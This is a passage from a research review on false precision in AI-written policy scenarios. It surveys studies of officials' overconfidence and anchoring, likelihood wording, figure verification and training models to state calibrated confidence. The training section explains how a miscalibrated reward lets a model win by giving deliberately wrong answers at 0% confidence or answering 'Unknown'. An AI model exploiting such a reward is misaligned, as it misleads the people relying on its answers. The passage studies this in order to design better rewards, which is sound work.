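An official who edits a draft may have to add numbers as well as read them. In a second experiment, the 208 officials judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, including one on whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half gave percentages, and half chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two halves fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted all the answers to the same seven levels.

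The officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. The gap depends on what number each phrase stands for, and it is between 6% and 11% under other reasonable conversions. Percentages led officials to give more extreme answers, on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for phrases. This excess certainty accounted for the whole gap, which came mostly from the weakest forecasters. Among officials with better-than-median scores, the format made no significant difference.

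The first experiment is therefore more relevant to officials who read a scenario, and the second to officials who edit one. Someone who changes "unemployment will probably rise" to "there is a 90% chance that unemployment will rise" may add confidence that was in neither the evidence nor the original draft.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later measured officials' overconfidence on a much larger scale, collecting 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials. They came from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries and were attending four defence colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time (the article gives 58% in one place). Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

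The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have given a better score, 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Being less certain about everything would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

They were also too ready to believe what a question suggested. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. An official who asks whether 7.3% unemployment is plausible may make the same mistake, because a scenario gives reasons why its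 outcome could happen and none for the alternatives.

Some officials spent about two minutes reading a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart of the results. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). They would still have scored better by answering 50% every time, but the warning closed about 40% of that gap. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

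These were quick survey answers, and officials take more care over real decisions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. An official who skims an AI's draft shortly before a meeting is probably in a position more like that of Friedman's participants than that of the Canadian analysts.

### Anchors and reference points in government

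Civil servants are susceptible to anchoring in their own work. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues repeated two Italian experiments with 1,221 managers and employees in the British public sector. Participants set a time limit, in days, for answering citizens' emails in one experiment and rated an employee's performance in the other. As in Italy, those who first saw a high number gave higher answers than those who first saw a low one, although the size of the effect differed.

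Nagtegaal and colleagues also asked some participants for two reasons why the number they had seen was inappropriate. This reduced the anchoring, though how well it worked seemed to depend on the context. An earlier attempt to reduce anchoring by teaching public employees about it had failed.

Neither task involved estimating an unknown quantity such as future unemployment. A time limit for emails is a choice, and last year's performance rating may be reasonable evidence about this year's. The experiments show that numbers already on the page influence civil servants, but not how much a figure in a scenario would influence an economist in a finance ministry.

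Research on elected politicians has concentrated on reference points, the starting positions from which people judge gains and losses. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task was based on a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In its standard form, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The same options can also be described by the number who die.

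*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports that 41% of the politicians chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80% did when they were described in terms of deaths. The figures for citizens were 36% and 71%, so the wording affected politicians at least as much.

In another task, a government loan scheme should have recovered its full cost of $500 million but had fallen short. The department running it asked for another $100 million, which it projected would recover all the missing money. Among the politicians, 84% supported the request, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to abandon money already spent. In that case, support would be expected to rise with the size of the shortfall, but it was no higher for $200 million than for $50 million. Approving the money was also sensible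 if the projection was right. The answers may therefore show how readily politicians accept a department's figure, even when its previous projection for the same scheme was wrong.

Politicians also make the conjunction error, which can make a detailed story seem more likely than a simple one. Vis and Stolwijk (*In 'A League of Their Own?'*) gave Dutch local politicians and students a description of a woman who sounded like a feminist. Both groups tended to rate "bank employee and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than one of its parts alone. The students did so slightly more often, but the difference was only marginally significant.

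Vis and Stolwijk also describe a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which found that experiments usually have similar effects on political elites and the public. There are exceptions. In an earlier experiment, Dutch members of parliament were less likely than students to exaggerate very small probabilities. And when 1,291 local politicians in Belgium prioritised issues, the order of the information did not affect their choices. Results from public samples are therefore a reasonable first guess about how officials will respond, but a poor substitute for testing officials directly.

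### Whether policymakers use the range

Giving a range helps only if readers take its width into account. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test whether policymakers, practitioners and researchers do this. They asked participants what effects they expected from development programmes, then showed them results from evaluations of such programmes.

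Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than practitioners and researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants then changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt describes this inattention as not adequately considering the variance of estimates.

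The mistake can be large. The official in the earlier example, who expected 5% unemployment, should move only 15% of the way towards a forecast of 7.3% if its 90% range is 8 percentage points wide. If the range ran only from 7% to 7.6%, the official should move 97% of the way. Someone who ignores the range would move equally far in both cases. However, Vivalt and Coville's participants were judging evaluations rather than forecasts.

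### Advice from an AI

An AI that gives bad figures can still leave its users better informed. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). A control group had an older, weaker model that did not offer forecasts.

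The overconfident assistant forecast very poorly on its own, overestimating the number of migrants by 471% and the number of new AI papers by 322%, while the better assistant missed by 20% and 55%. Yet in the version published in 2025, people using either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had an unusually large effect on this result. Without it, the better assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

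Most people have little idea how many commercial flights there are, so even a poor figure may bring them closer to the right order of magnitude. Participants could also ask the assistant for facts and ignore its forecast. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it had no group working without AI. An economist who already has a good estimate of unemployment would benefit less from a bad assistant, and following it could do more harm.

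The overconfident assistant may also have damaged the group's combined judgement. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the error of the median forecasts was 0.26 for people with the overconfident assistant and 0.13 for the control group, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. This result was exploratory, and with the Bitcoin question included, the control group had the larger error. Individuals can improve on average while the median gets worse if the assistant pushes many of them in the same wrong direction, so five colleagues who have all consulted the same model are not five independent checks on its figure.

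The experiment does not isolate the effect of precision. The better assistant had instructions to give probabilities to two decimal places, but also to distinguish only as many degrees of doubt as a problem allowed.

An AI can weaken an anchor as well as supply one. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. BIT, a company that applies behavioural science to policy, asked them whether the United States has more or fewer births a day than a given number, either 100 or 50,000, and then asked for their own estimate. Participants knew that the number was random. Among those without an AI, the higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000. Among those who had to consult a chatbot before answering, it raised the median by only 2,000.

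The correct answer is about 9,900, which a model can recall or work out from published statistics. No such answer exists for unemployment in 2031. The groups may also have differed, because 94% of those without an AI finished the survey but only 70% of those who had to use one did.

In another of BIT's tasks, the chatbot made a bias worse. Participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and some saw an extra option meant only to make the most expensive one look like a bargain. The chatbot could correctly identify the trick and still recommend the expensive subscription.

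### When readers know that an AI made the forecast

Readers may give a figure less weight if they know that it came from an AI. In August 2024, 1,800 American investors estimated the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They then all read the same forecast of 5%, with the same reasoning, and could revise their estimates. The named source of the forecast varied: Goldman Sachs analysts, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or an AI model.

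On average, investors moved their first estimates about halfway to the forecast. They moved them less when the analysts had used AI, and they found the forecast from the AI alone least credible. In a follow-up with 600 people, naming ChatGPT as the source did not restore trust. Another 600 people saw the forecast before learning its source, and they also lowered their opinion of it when the source was an AI.

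Part of the difference could come from Goldman Sachs's reputation, since the AI model had no famous name attached. Reputation cannot explain all of it, because the bank's name also appeared on the forecast that combined analysts and AI. The participants were private investors, and officials may feel differently about an AI that their own department has approved.

### The "synthetic foresight" argument

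One theory about nuclear crises predicts much more serious effects than a misplaced decimal. It uses the term "synthetic foresight" for futures that generative AI produces, and holds that they blur the line between exploring what might happen and predicting what will. The theory describes three ways in which this could make a crisis more dangerous:

- Planners may get used to an unlikely escalation because a model keeps producing it. If simulations often end with China using nuclear weapons in response to American naval activity near Taiwan, that response could become a standard planning assumption.
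- A model may turn an ambiguous act into clear evidence of hostility. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but it limited the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts understood the restraint, which a model might have missed.
- One side may raise its alert level because of a simulated attack. The other may take this as preparation for a real one and respond in the same way, which would seem to confirm the simulation.

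These arguments are theoretical, supported mainly by older research on intelligence failures and by fictional crises written with help from ChatGPT. Language models have repeatedly escalated conflicts in simulated war games, but those results don't show how officials respond to the models. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, the human players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. Other scholars think AI could help leaders understand an opponent's point of view and find ways to avoid escalation.

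The first mechanism could also operate in ordinary policy work if a team comes to expect mass unemployment because it appears repeatedly in a model's scenarios.

### The experiment closest to the question

None of these experiments tested whether officials respond differently to a language model's scenarios when the figures are exact rather than rounded or given as ranges. The closest studies provide only indirect evidence of how officials would respond.

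A figure such as 7.3% would probably shift officials' own estimates towards it, since numbers influenced civil servants in both Britain and Italy. It is less certain that "7.3%" would shift them more than "about 7%", because the evidence that precision adds to the effect comes from studies of other groups, and some experts in those studies distrusted figures that were too exact.

Labelling the scenario as AI-generated might weaken the pull of its figures, but general distrust of AI does not help officials tell good figures from bad ones. Someone who discounts every AI estimate by the same amount will be less misled by an invented figure but will also learn less from a sound one. The label may also be lost when an official copies the 7.3% into a briefing under the department's name, leaving later readers no reason to discount it.

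Replacing the figure with "4% to 12%" would be more honest, and experiments with the public suggest that it would reduce trust only slightly. But it might not change the decision much. If officials pay as little attention to the width of a range as Vivalt and Coville's participants did, many would still plan for about 8%, the middle of the range.

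## Prompts, formats and checks for honest numbers

A policy team usually cannot retrain a language model, but it can change the request, the format of the answer and the checks a draft must pass. Researchers have tested such measures mostly on factual questions, probability problems and single words, so any claim that they work as well for scenarios is an inference.

### Asking for a range first

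A team can ask for a 90% range before a single value, because a figure such as "7.3%" could anchor the range if the model writes it first. This argument rests on anchoring research, not on a direct test of the order. Naming the confidence level has better support, because it improved newer models' coverage.

The model's range will probably still be too narrow. If the team has past cases with known answers, it can widen the range with conformal prediction, which worked well in tests by Epstein and colleagues. Telling the model to think harder is not a reliable substitute. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, doing so widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage.

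Asking a model for several estimates at once can make false precision worse. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. The model's single answer was 2%. Its five estimates ran from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The extra decimals are meaningless. The five estimates are also not independent, because the model wrote them all in one reply.

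Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, on models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, but the only effect big enough to matter by the study's own standard was an increase in error. With the five-estimate format, gpt-oss-120b became less sure of outcomes that were given in the prompt as having happened.

A later experiment used problems that have a correct probability. Asking for weights as well as five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the same five estimates with or without the weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for weights, not from using them. Working through the arithmetic in short steps brought errors close to the minimum, but that helps only when there is something to calculate.

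### Repeating the request

A team can see which digits change by sending the same request ten times in separate conversations. If the ten answers for unemployment in 2031 range from 6.6% to 8.1%, the decimal in any one of them is meaningless, and the team should report the whole range instead of choosing an answer it likes.

But "6.6% to 8.1%" is narrower than the warranted range of 4% to 12% in the earlier example, because all ten answers share the same model's mistakes.

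Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found that models can be consistent without being accurate. They asked 19 models, ten times per word, for the probability meant by words such as "unlikely". When also asked for an explanation, most models answered more consistently, but the answers were still higher than people's and varied more between models. A team should therefore repeat a request with several models, although these may share mistakes.

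### Labelling figures or leaving them out

A team can tell the model to label every figure as sourced, calculated or assumed. A sourced figure comes from a named document or person, a calculated figure has its calculation shown in the text, and an assumed figure is one the writer chose to define the scenario. If no label fits, as with the 7.3% in the invented scenario, the figure should be removed.

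A model might label an invented figure "sourced", much as AI systems often misclassified claims in RAND's test. Each label should therefore come with something a person can check, such as a page number, a formula or the name of whoever chose the assumption. A NUSAP grade could show how good the source is.

Many figures can be left out. A team asking whether job centres could cope with a surge in applicants may need only "several times as many as today". This doesn't suit a budget, which needs amounts, and it is needlessly vague when the evidence supports a useful range.

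### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A program can check some of the sourced figures. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a system designed at the World Bank for cases where a model finds the right figure but then misquotes it. It works in five steps:

1. A user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024, and the model requests the figure from a statistical database.
2. The database returns a record containing an identifier, the indicator, the country, the year, the value and the unit.
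3. The model writes its answer and puts the figure inside a tag that carries the record's identifier.
4. A separate program finds the record and compares its value with the figure in the answer.
5. The display marks the figure as verified if the two match and adds a warning if they don't. A figure with no tag gets no mark, which tells the reader that nobody has checked it.

The institution decides what counts as a match. It can require identical values, allow rounding, treat "5K" and "5,000" as the same, or accept a small difference if the text says "about". The model cannot produce the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because only the display program can add it.

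In Solatorio's demonstration, the recorded growth rate was 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The program added a warning because the rule required identical values. To pass, the model would have had to print all 14 decimal places, which would be false precision for an estimate of economic growth.

Allowing rounding solves that problem but can let wrong figures pass. Under Solatorio's definition, the program rounds both values before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, a wrong figure of 6.3% would match the correct 5.69%, because both become 6%. An institution should therefore also limit the number of digits in the displayed figure.

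The program compares numbers and does not check the sentence around them. If the model attached the Philippine figure to Indonesia, the figure would still pass, though a reader who opened the record could spot the mistake. The system also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio writes that early experiments achieved "reasonable recall" but gives no rate. He leaves sums, ratios and users' reactions to the marks for future work.

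The system can check that a scenario draft has correctly copied today's unemployment rate, because a statistical office has published it, but it cannot do this for the rate in 2031. If an institution stored its own forecast of 7.3% as a record, the system would mark the figure as verified. The mark would mean only that the model had copied the forecast correctly, but readers could easily think that someone had confirmed the forecast itself, so forecasts should have a different mark.

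### Official words for likelihood and confidence

Some institutions give likelihood words fixed meanings. In the IPCC's reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. The IPCC has a separate confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", which reflects the quality and quantity of the evidence and how much experts agree. The US intelligence community and British Defence Intelligence each have their own list of likelihood words.

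*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared these lists with what readers think the words mean. The table gives the official probabilities at the time, and the last column gives ranges that Ho and colleagues derived from Americans' answers.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | Derived from readers |
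|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | below 10% | 5–20% | below 10% | 0–15% |

The American and British ranges for "unlikely" overlap only at 20%, so officials from the two countries could read a joint assessment quite differently.

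Ho and colleagues derived the last column by asking people for the lowest, highest and best probability for each phrase. They used the answers to estimate how well each phrase fitted every probability, and set the boundary between two phrases where the second began to fit better than the first.

They then tested the ranges on readers in Britain and Australia, who saw eight sentences from an IPCC report. Although these readers had the IPCC's conversion table available, their best estimates fell inside its ranges only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia, compared with 50% and 45% for the ranges derived from the American answers.

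A second study used 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to derive a list and 27 British analysts to test it. The British analysts' judgements matched the new list 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the British list.

These results show that official ranges often differ from ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues compared the new ranges with existing answers but did not test the new lists on readers, so the results do not show how well people would understand the lists in practice. Some of the new ranges are also wider, so more answers were bound to fall inside them.

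Ho and colleagues recommend putting numbers next to probability words, as in "very likely (90% to 95%)". The numbers help because people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recounts. "Unlikely" could therefore suggest different probabilities for a mild recession and a banking collapse.

Likelihood words describe events, so they cannot replace an unemployment rate. A team has to turn the rate into an event first, for example by saying that unemployment is "likely" to exceed 7%.

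### Whether models use the words consistently

Models have long interpreted expressions of uncertainty differently from people. In 2024, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, found that GPT-4's interpretations differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 expressions.

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they ranked 11 expressions of probability in the same order as people did. But the models tended to assign higher probabilities than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", a patient may infer a lower risk than the number the model would give.

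Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting number by 4.5 points on average. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25 points they would have been off by answering 50% every time. The models had no official list to follow, so the test shows how they use the words by default.

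Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether the words models use to express likelihood predict correct answers. They assembled a table of the probabilities people attach to 115 expressions and used it to score answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the expressions separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did worse than chance.

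Duan and colleagues then gave each expression a new value for each model, based on how often the model was right when it used that expression. The method needs no retraining and works from a single answer, but it requires many questions with known answers, which a scenario set in 2031 doesn't provide.

Confidence labels are even harder for models to get right. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the IPCC's confidence labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose the original label from "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people without expertise in climate science. With web search, its accuracy rose to 89.3%.

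Lacombe and colleagues credit the improvement to better evidence. But the IPCC's public reports print each label after its statement, so the search may have found the labels. A search can't do that for a statement a model has just written, because no label for it has been published. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens.

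A team can keep likelihood wording consistent by asking the model for a percentage and having a simple program choose the corresponding word from the official list. The word and the number will match, although both may be wrong. A person who knows the evidence should assign the confidence label.

### Reporting possibility and ignorance separately

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) compares two forecasts of 50%, one from a statistician who has flipped a coin 100 times and the other from a pundit who knows almost nothing about the two obscure teams in a match.

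Lawson, who works on weather forecasting, suggests giving each outcome a possibility between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these values do not have to add up to 1. Two other measures follow from them:

*ignorance = 1 − highest possibility*

*conditional necessity = 1 − (highest possibility among the other outcomes / highest possibility overall)*

Ignorance measures how far the forecaster is from fully backing any outcome, and conditional necessity measures how clearly they favor one outcome over the others. The table applies the idea to unemployment, with invented values.

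| Unemployment in 2031 | Possibility |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | 0.2 |
| 4% to just under 6% | 0.5 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 0.6 |
| 8% to 12% | 0.5 |
| Above 12% | 0.1 |

Ignorance is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. The conditional necessity of the leading outcome is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 0.17, so that outcome is only slightly ahead of its neighbours.

Once the outcome is known, Lawson's scorecard evaluates the forecast with five numbers. Most of them use rescaled possibilities, which here means dividing each value by 0.6 so that the highest becomes 1. If unemployment turns out to be 9%, the scorecard reads:

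- **Depth of truth**, the rescaled possibility of what happened: 0.83.
- **Diffuseness**, the average rescaled possibility of all five outcomes: 0.63.
- **Support margin**, the difference between those two: 0.20. A positive value means that the forecast favoured the true outcome over an average one.
- **Ignorance**, which does not change: 0.4.
- **Conditional necessity of the truth**: 0, because the true outcome was not the leading one.

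Lawson plans to have a language model turn values for possibility, ignorance and conditional necessity into plain-language warnings for different readers. A separate forecasting system would produce the values, so the model would supply only the words. Lawson reports that preliminary work has greatly reduced hallucination, but gives no figures.

The scorecard is far from ready for policy scenarios. Lawson demonstrates it on constructed examples and 800 days of synthetic forecasts, and has not yet derived a proper scoring rule, so forecasters might be able to score better by misreporting their beliefs. A policy team would also need a basis for values such as 0.6, or it would just be adding more unsupported decimals. Gregory Lewis proposes giving a probability and saying how easily new information could change it, which conveys much of the same information in a more familiar form.

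### The invented scenario, rewritten

This version of the scenario uses ranges, labels and a likelihood word from the American list. All its figures and sources are still invented.

> *Invented scenario, revised.* Unemployment is 3% today (sourced: statistical office). Suppose that companies automate clerical work faster than their former staff can retrain, and that 1.2 million clerks lose their jobs by 2031 (assumed). Unemployment would then be between 4% and 12% (sourced: specialists' 90% range) and would be likely (55% to 80%) to exceed 7% (sourced: same specialists). The specialists have low confidence in both judgements because they know of no comparable case. New data centres compete with households for power, and electricity prices rise. The government opens an emergency retraining scheme. If 10% to 50% of the clerks enrol in its first year (assumed), it will need 120,000 to 600,000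 places (calculated: 10% and 50% of 1.2 million).

The new version is more than twice as long, and the brackets keep interrupting the story. It reads like a planning document rather than a news report from 2031, as the original did. A range of 120,000 to 600,000 people is also harder to picture than 412,000. The new version leaves out the electricity price because a team planning a retraining scheme doesn't need it, but an energy ministry would want a range for it.

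The story would be easier to read with the sources in a table below it. The ranges and the word "suppose" should stay in the sentences, because officials may copy a sentence into a briefing without the table, and because the ranges will probably reduce readers' trust only slightly.

The range for places is also useful to the ministry. Given a figure of 412,000, officials might simply plan for that many places. From the revised version, they can see that the scheme may have to be five times as large in one case as in another, depending on how many clerks enrol.

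## Training models to state uncertainty honestly

Prompts and checks leave the model itself unchanged, but developers can also train it by rewarding honest statements of confidence more than bluffing. Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

### Why the Brier score favours honesty

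Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model must state its confidence, *q*. The Brier score gives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

*0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21*

The squared term on the right is zero when *q* is 70% and positive otherwise. The 0.21 doesn't depend on *q*, so stating 70% gives the lowest expected penalty. The last column of the table shows the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

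| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty | Expected right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

Right-or-wrong training pays the same for every level of confidence, so nothing in it corrects a model that always claims 100%.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Both terms are zero when *p* and *q* are zero, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

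### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by giving one point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. The expected reward becomes

*p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²*

The model now does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

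They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A calibration error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

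| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training the model to state its uncertainty honestly barely reduced its accuracy on HotpotQA. The improvement in honesty carried over only partly to the other tests, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The average gap there was still large, at 21 points. On unfamiliar subjects, the confidence levels the model assigned to contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

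Changing the reward mattered much more than changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is reasoning.

### When a wrong answer pays

The two parts of the reward must be weighted carefully. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model does better by giving one whenever its honest answer would probably be wrong.

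*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with three billion parameters was less accurate when trained with the double penalty than with right-or-wrong training. Its accuracy was 9.6% rather than 21.0% on hard HotpotQA questions, and 53.0% rather than 62.7% on easy ones. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The single penalty that Damani's team used did not cause this drop.

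Even a sound reward can discourage useful guesses. Under the single penalty, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that a model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added another point for a right answer, the share fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

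Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should decline to answer or guess with very low confidence. Guessing is a good choice in a forecasting test, but perhaps not in a policy scenario. "Unknown" cannot be mistaken for an estimate, whereas an official can copy a guessed figure into a briefing and leave out the note that gives it 5% confidence.

### Training only the stated confidence

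Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question and then states its confidence, *q*. The confidence is rewarded with the logarithmic score, which is ln(*q*) for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes extreme overconfidence more severely. A wrong answer scores −0.7 at 50% confidence and −4.6 at 99%.

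Training reduced the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Without further training, its error on medical exam questions fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, its error barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, but the model became better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with three to nine billion parameters.

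### Long texts and what readers conclude from them

A scenario contains many claims, so one confidence level at the end would not be enough. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a text by the forecasts its readers make. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if people who rely on its text give probabilities that match how often their forecasts are right.

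The training had two stages. In the first, a model wrote many answers to the same request, and another model merged them into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared in the answers. The original model then learned to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

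This kind of reward would penalise false precision if the outcome were known. Suppose unemployment turns out to be 6.1%. A reader who trusted "7.3%" might have put 99% of the probability on that value and spread the other 1% evenly over the 80 other tenths between 4% and 12%, which would score −9.0. A reader who saw "4% to 12%, with 90% confidence" and spread 90% evenly over all 81 values would score −4.5. The exact figure would lead to a higher score than the range only if unemployment were 7.3%.

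Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to state its uncertainty in paragraphs on trivia topics. Human and simulated readers were much better calibrated after reading these paragraphs than after reading those of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit extended to science and biomedical questions. The researchers told the human readers to ignore what they already knew, which officials would not do.

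The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, a task it had not practised. A version that had completed only the first stage made more accurate claims than the model trained for accuracy. The researchers think this is because it made more claims that were less precise but still correct. Training for honest uncertainty may therefore lead a model to leave out unnecessary detail as well as add percentages. A successor, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), has the model attach a confidence level to each claim and compares these levels with the facts. That could suit a scenario's background figures, which have sources, but not its figures for 2031.

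### Training on real forecasts

Policy teams need judgements about the future rather than answers to trivia, which are already fixed. Developers can train models to forecast news events that have already happened, provided the models see only information from before the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used this approach and improved forecasts on both its own test questions and 293 questions from Metaculus. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains models on live questions as the outcomes become known.

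Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scoring rules by training gpt-oss-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and testing it on 965 others, with outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead. All five rules reduced the Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, and the calibration error, from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.095.

In theory, all five scoring rules reward the same honest probability, but they penalise mistakes differently. The logarithmic rule gave the best calibration, and the rule that concentrated on probabilities near 50% gave the worst. Most of the comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

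Training on forecasts can also improve calibration on other tasks. Chandak and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles. Its forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated, and its calibration also improved on general tests of facts and reasoning. However, they removed every question with a numerical answer. They also left out long forecasts because it is "unclear how to grade these". Their results are therefore indirect evidence about whether such training would improve calibration in scenarios full of figures.

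### Training on numbers

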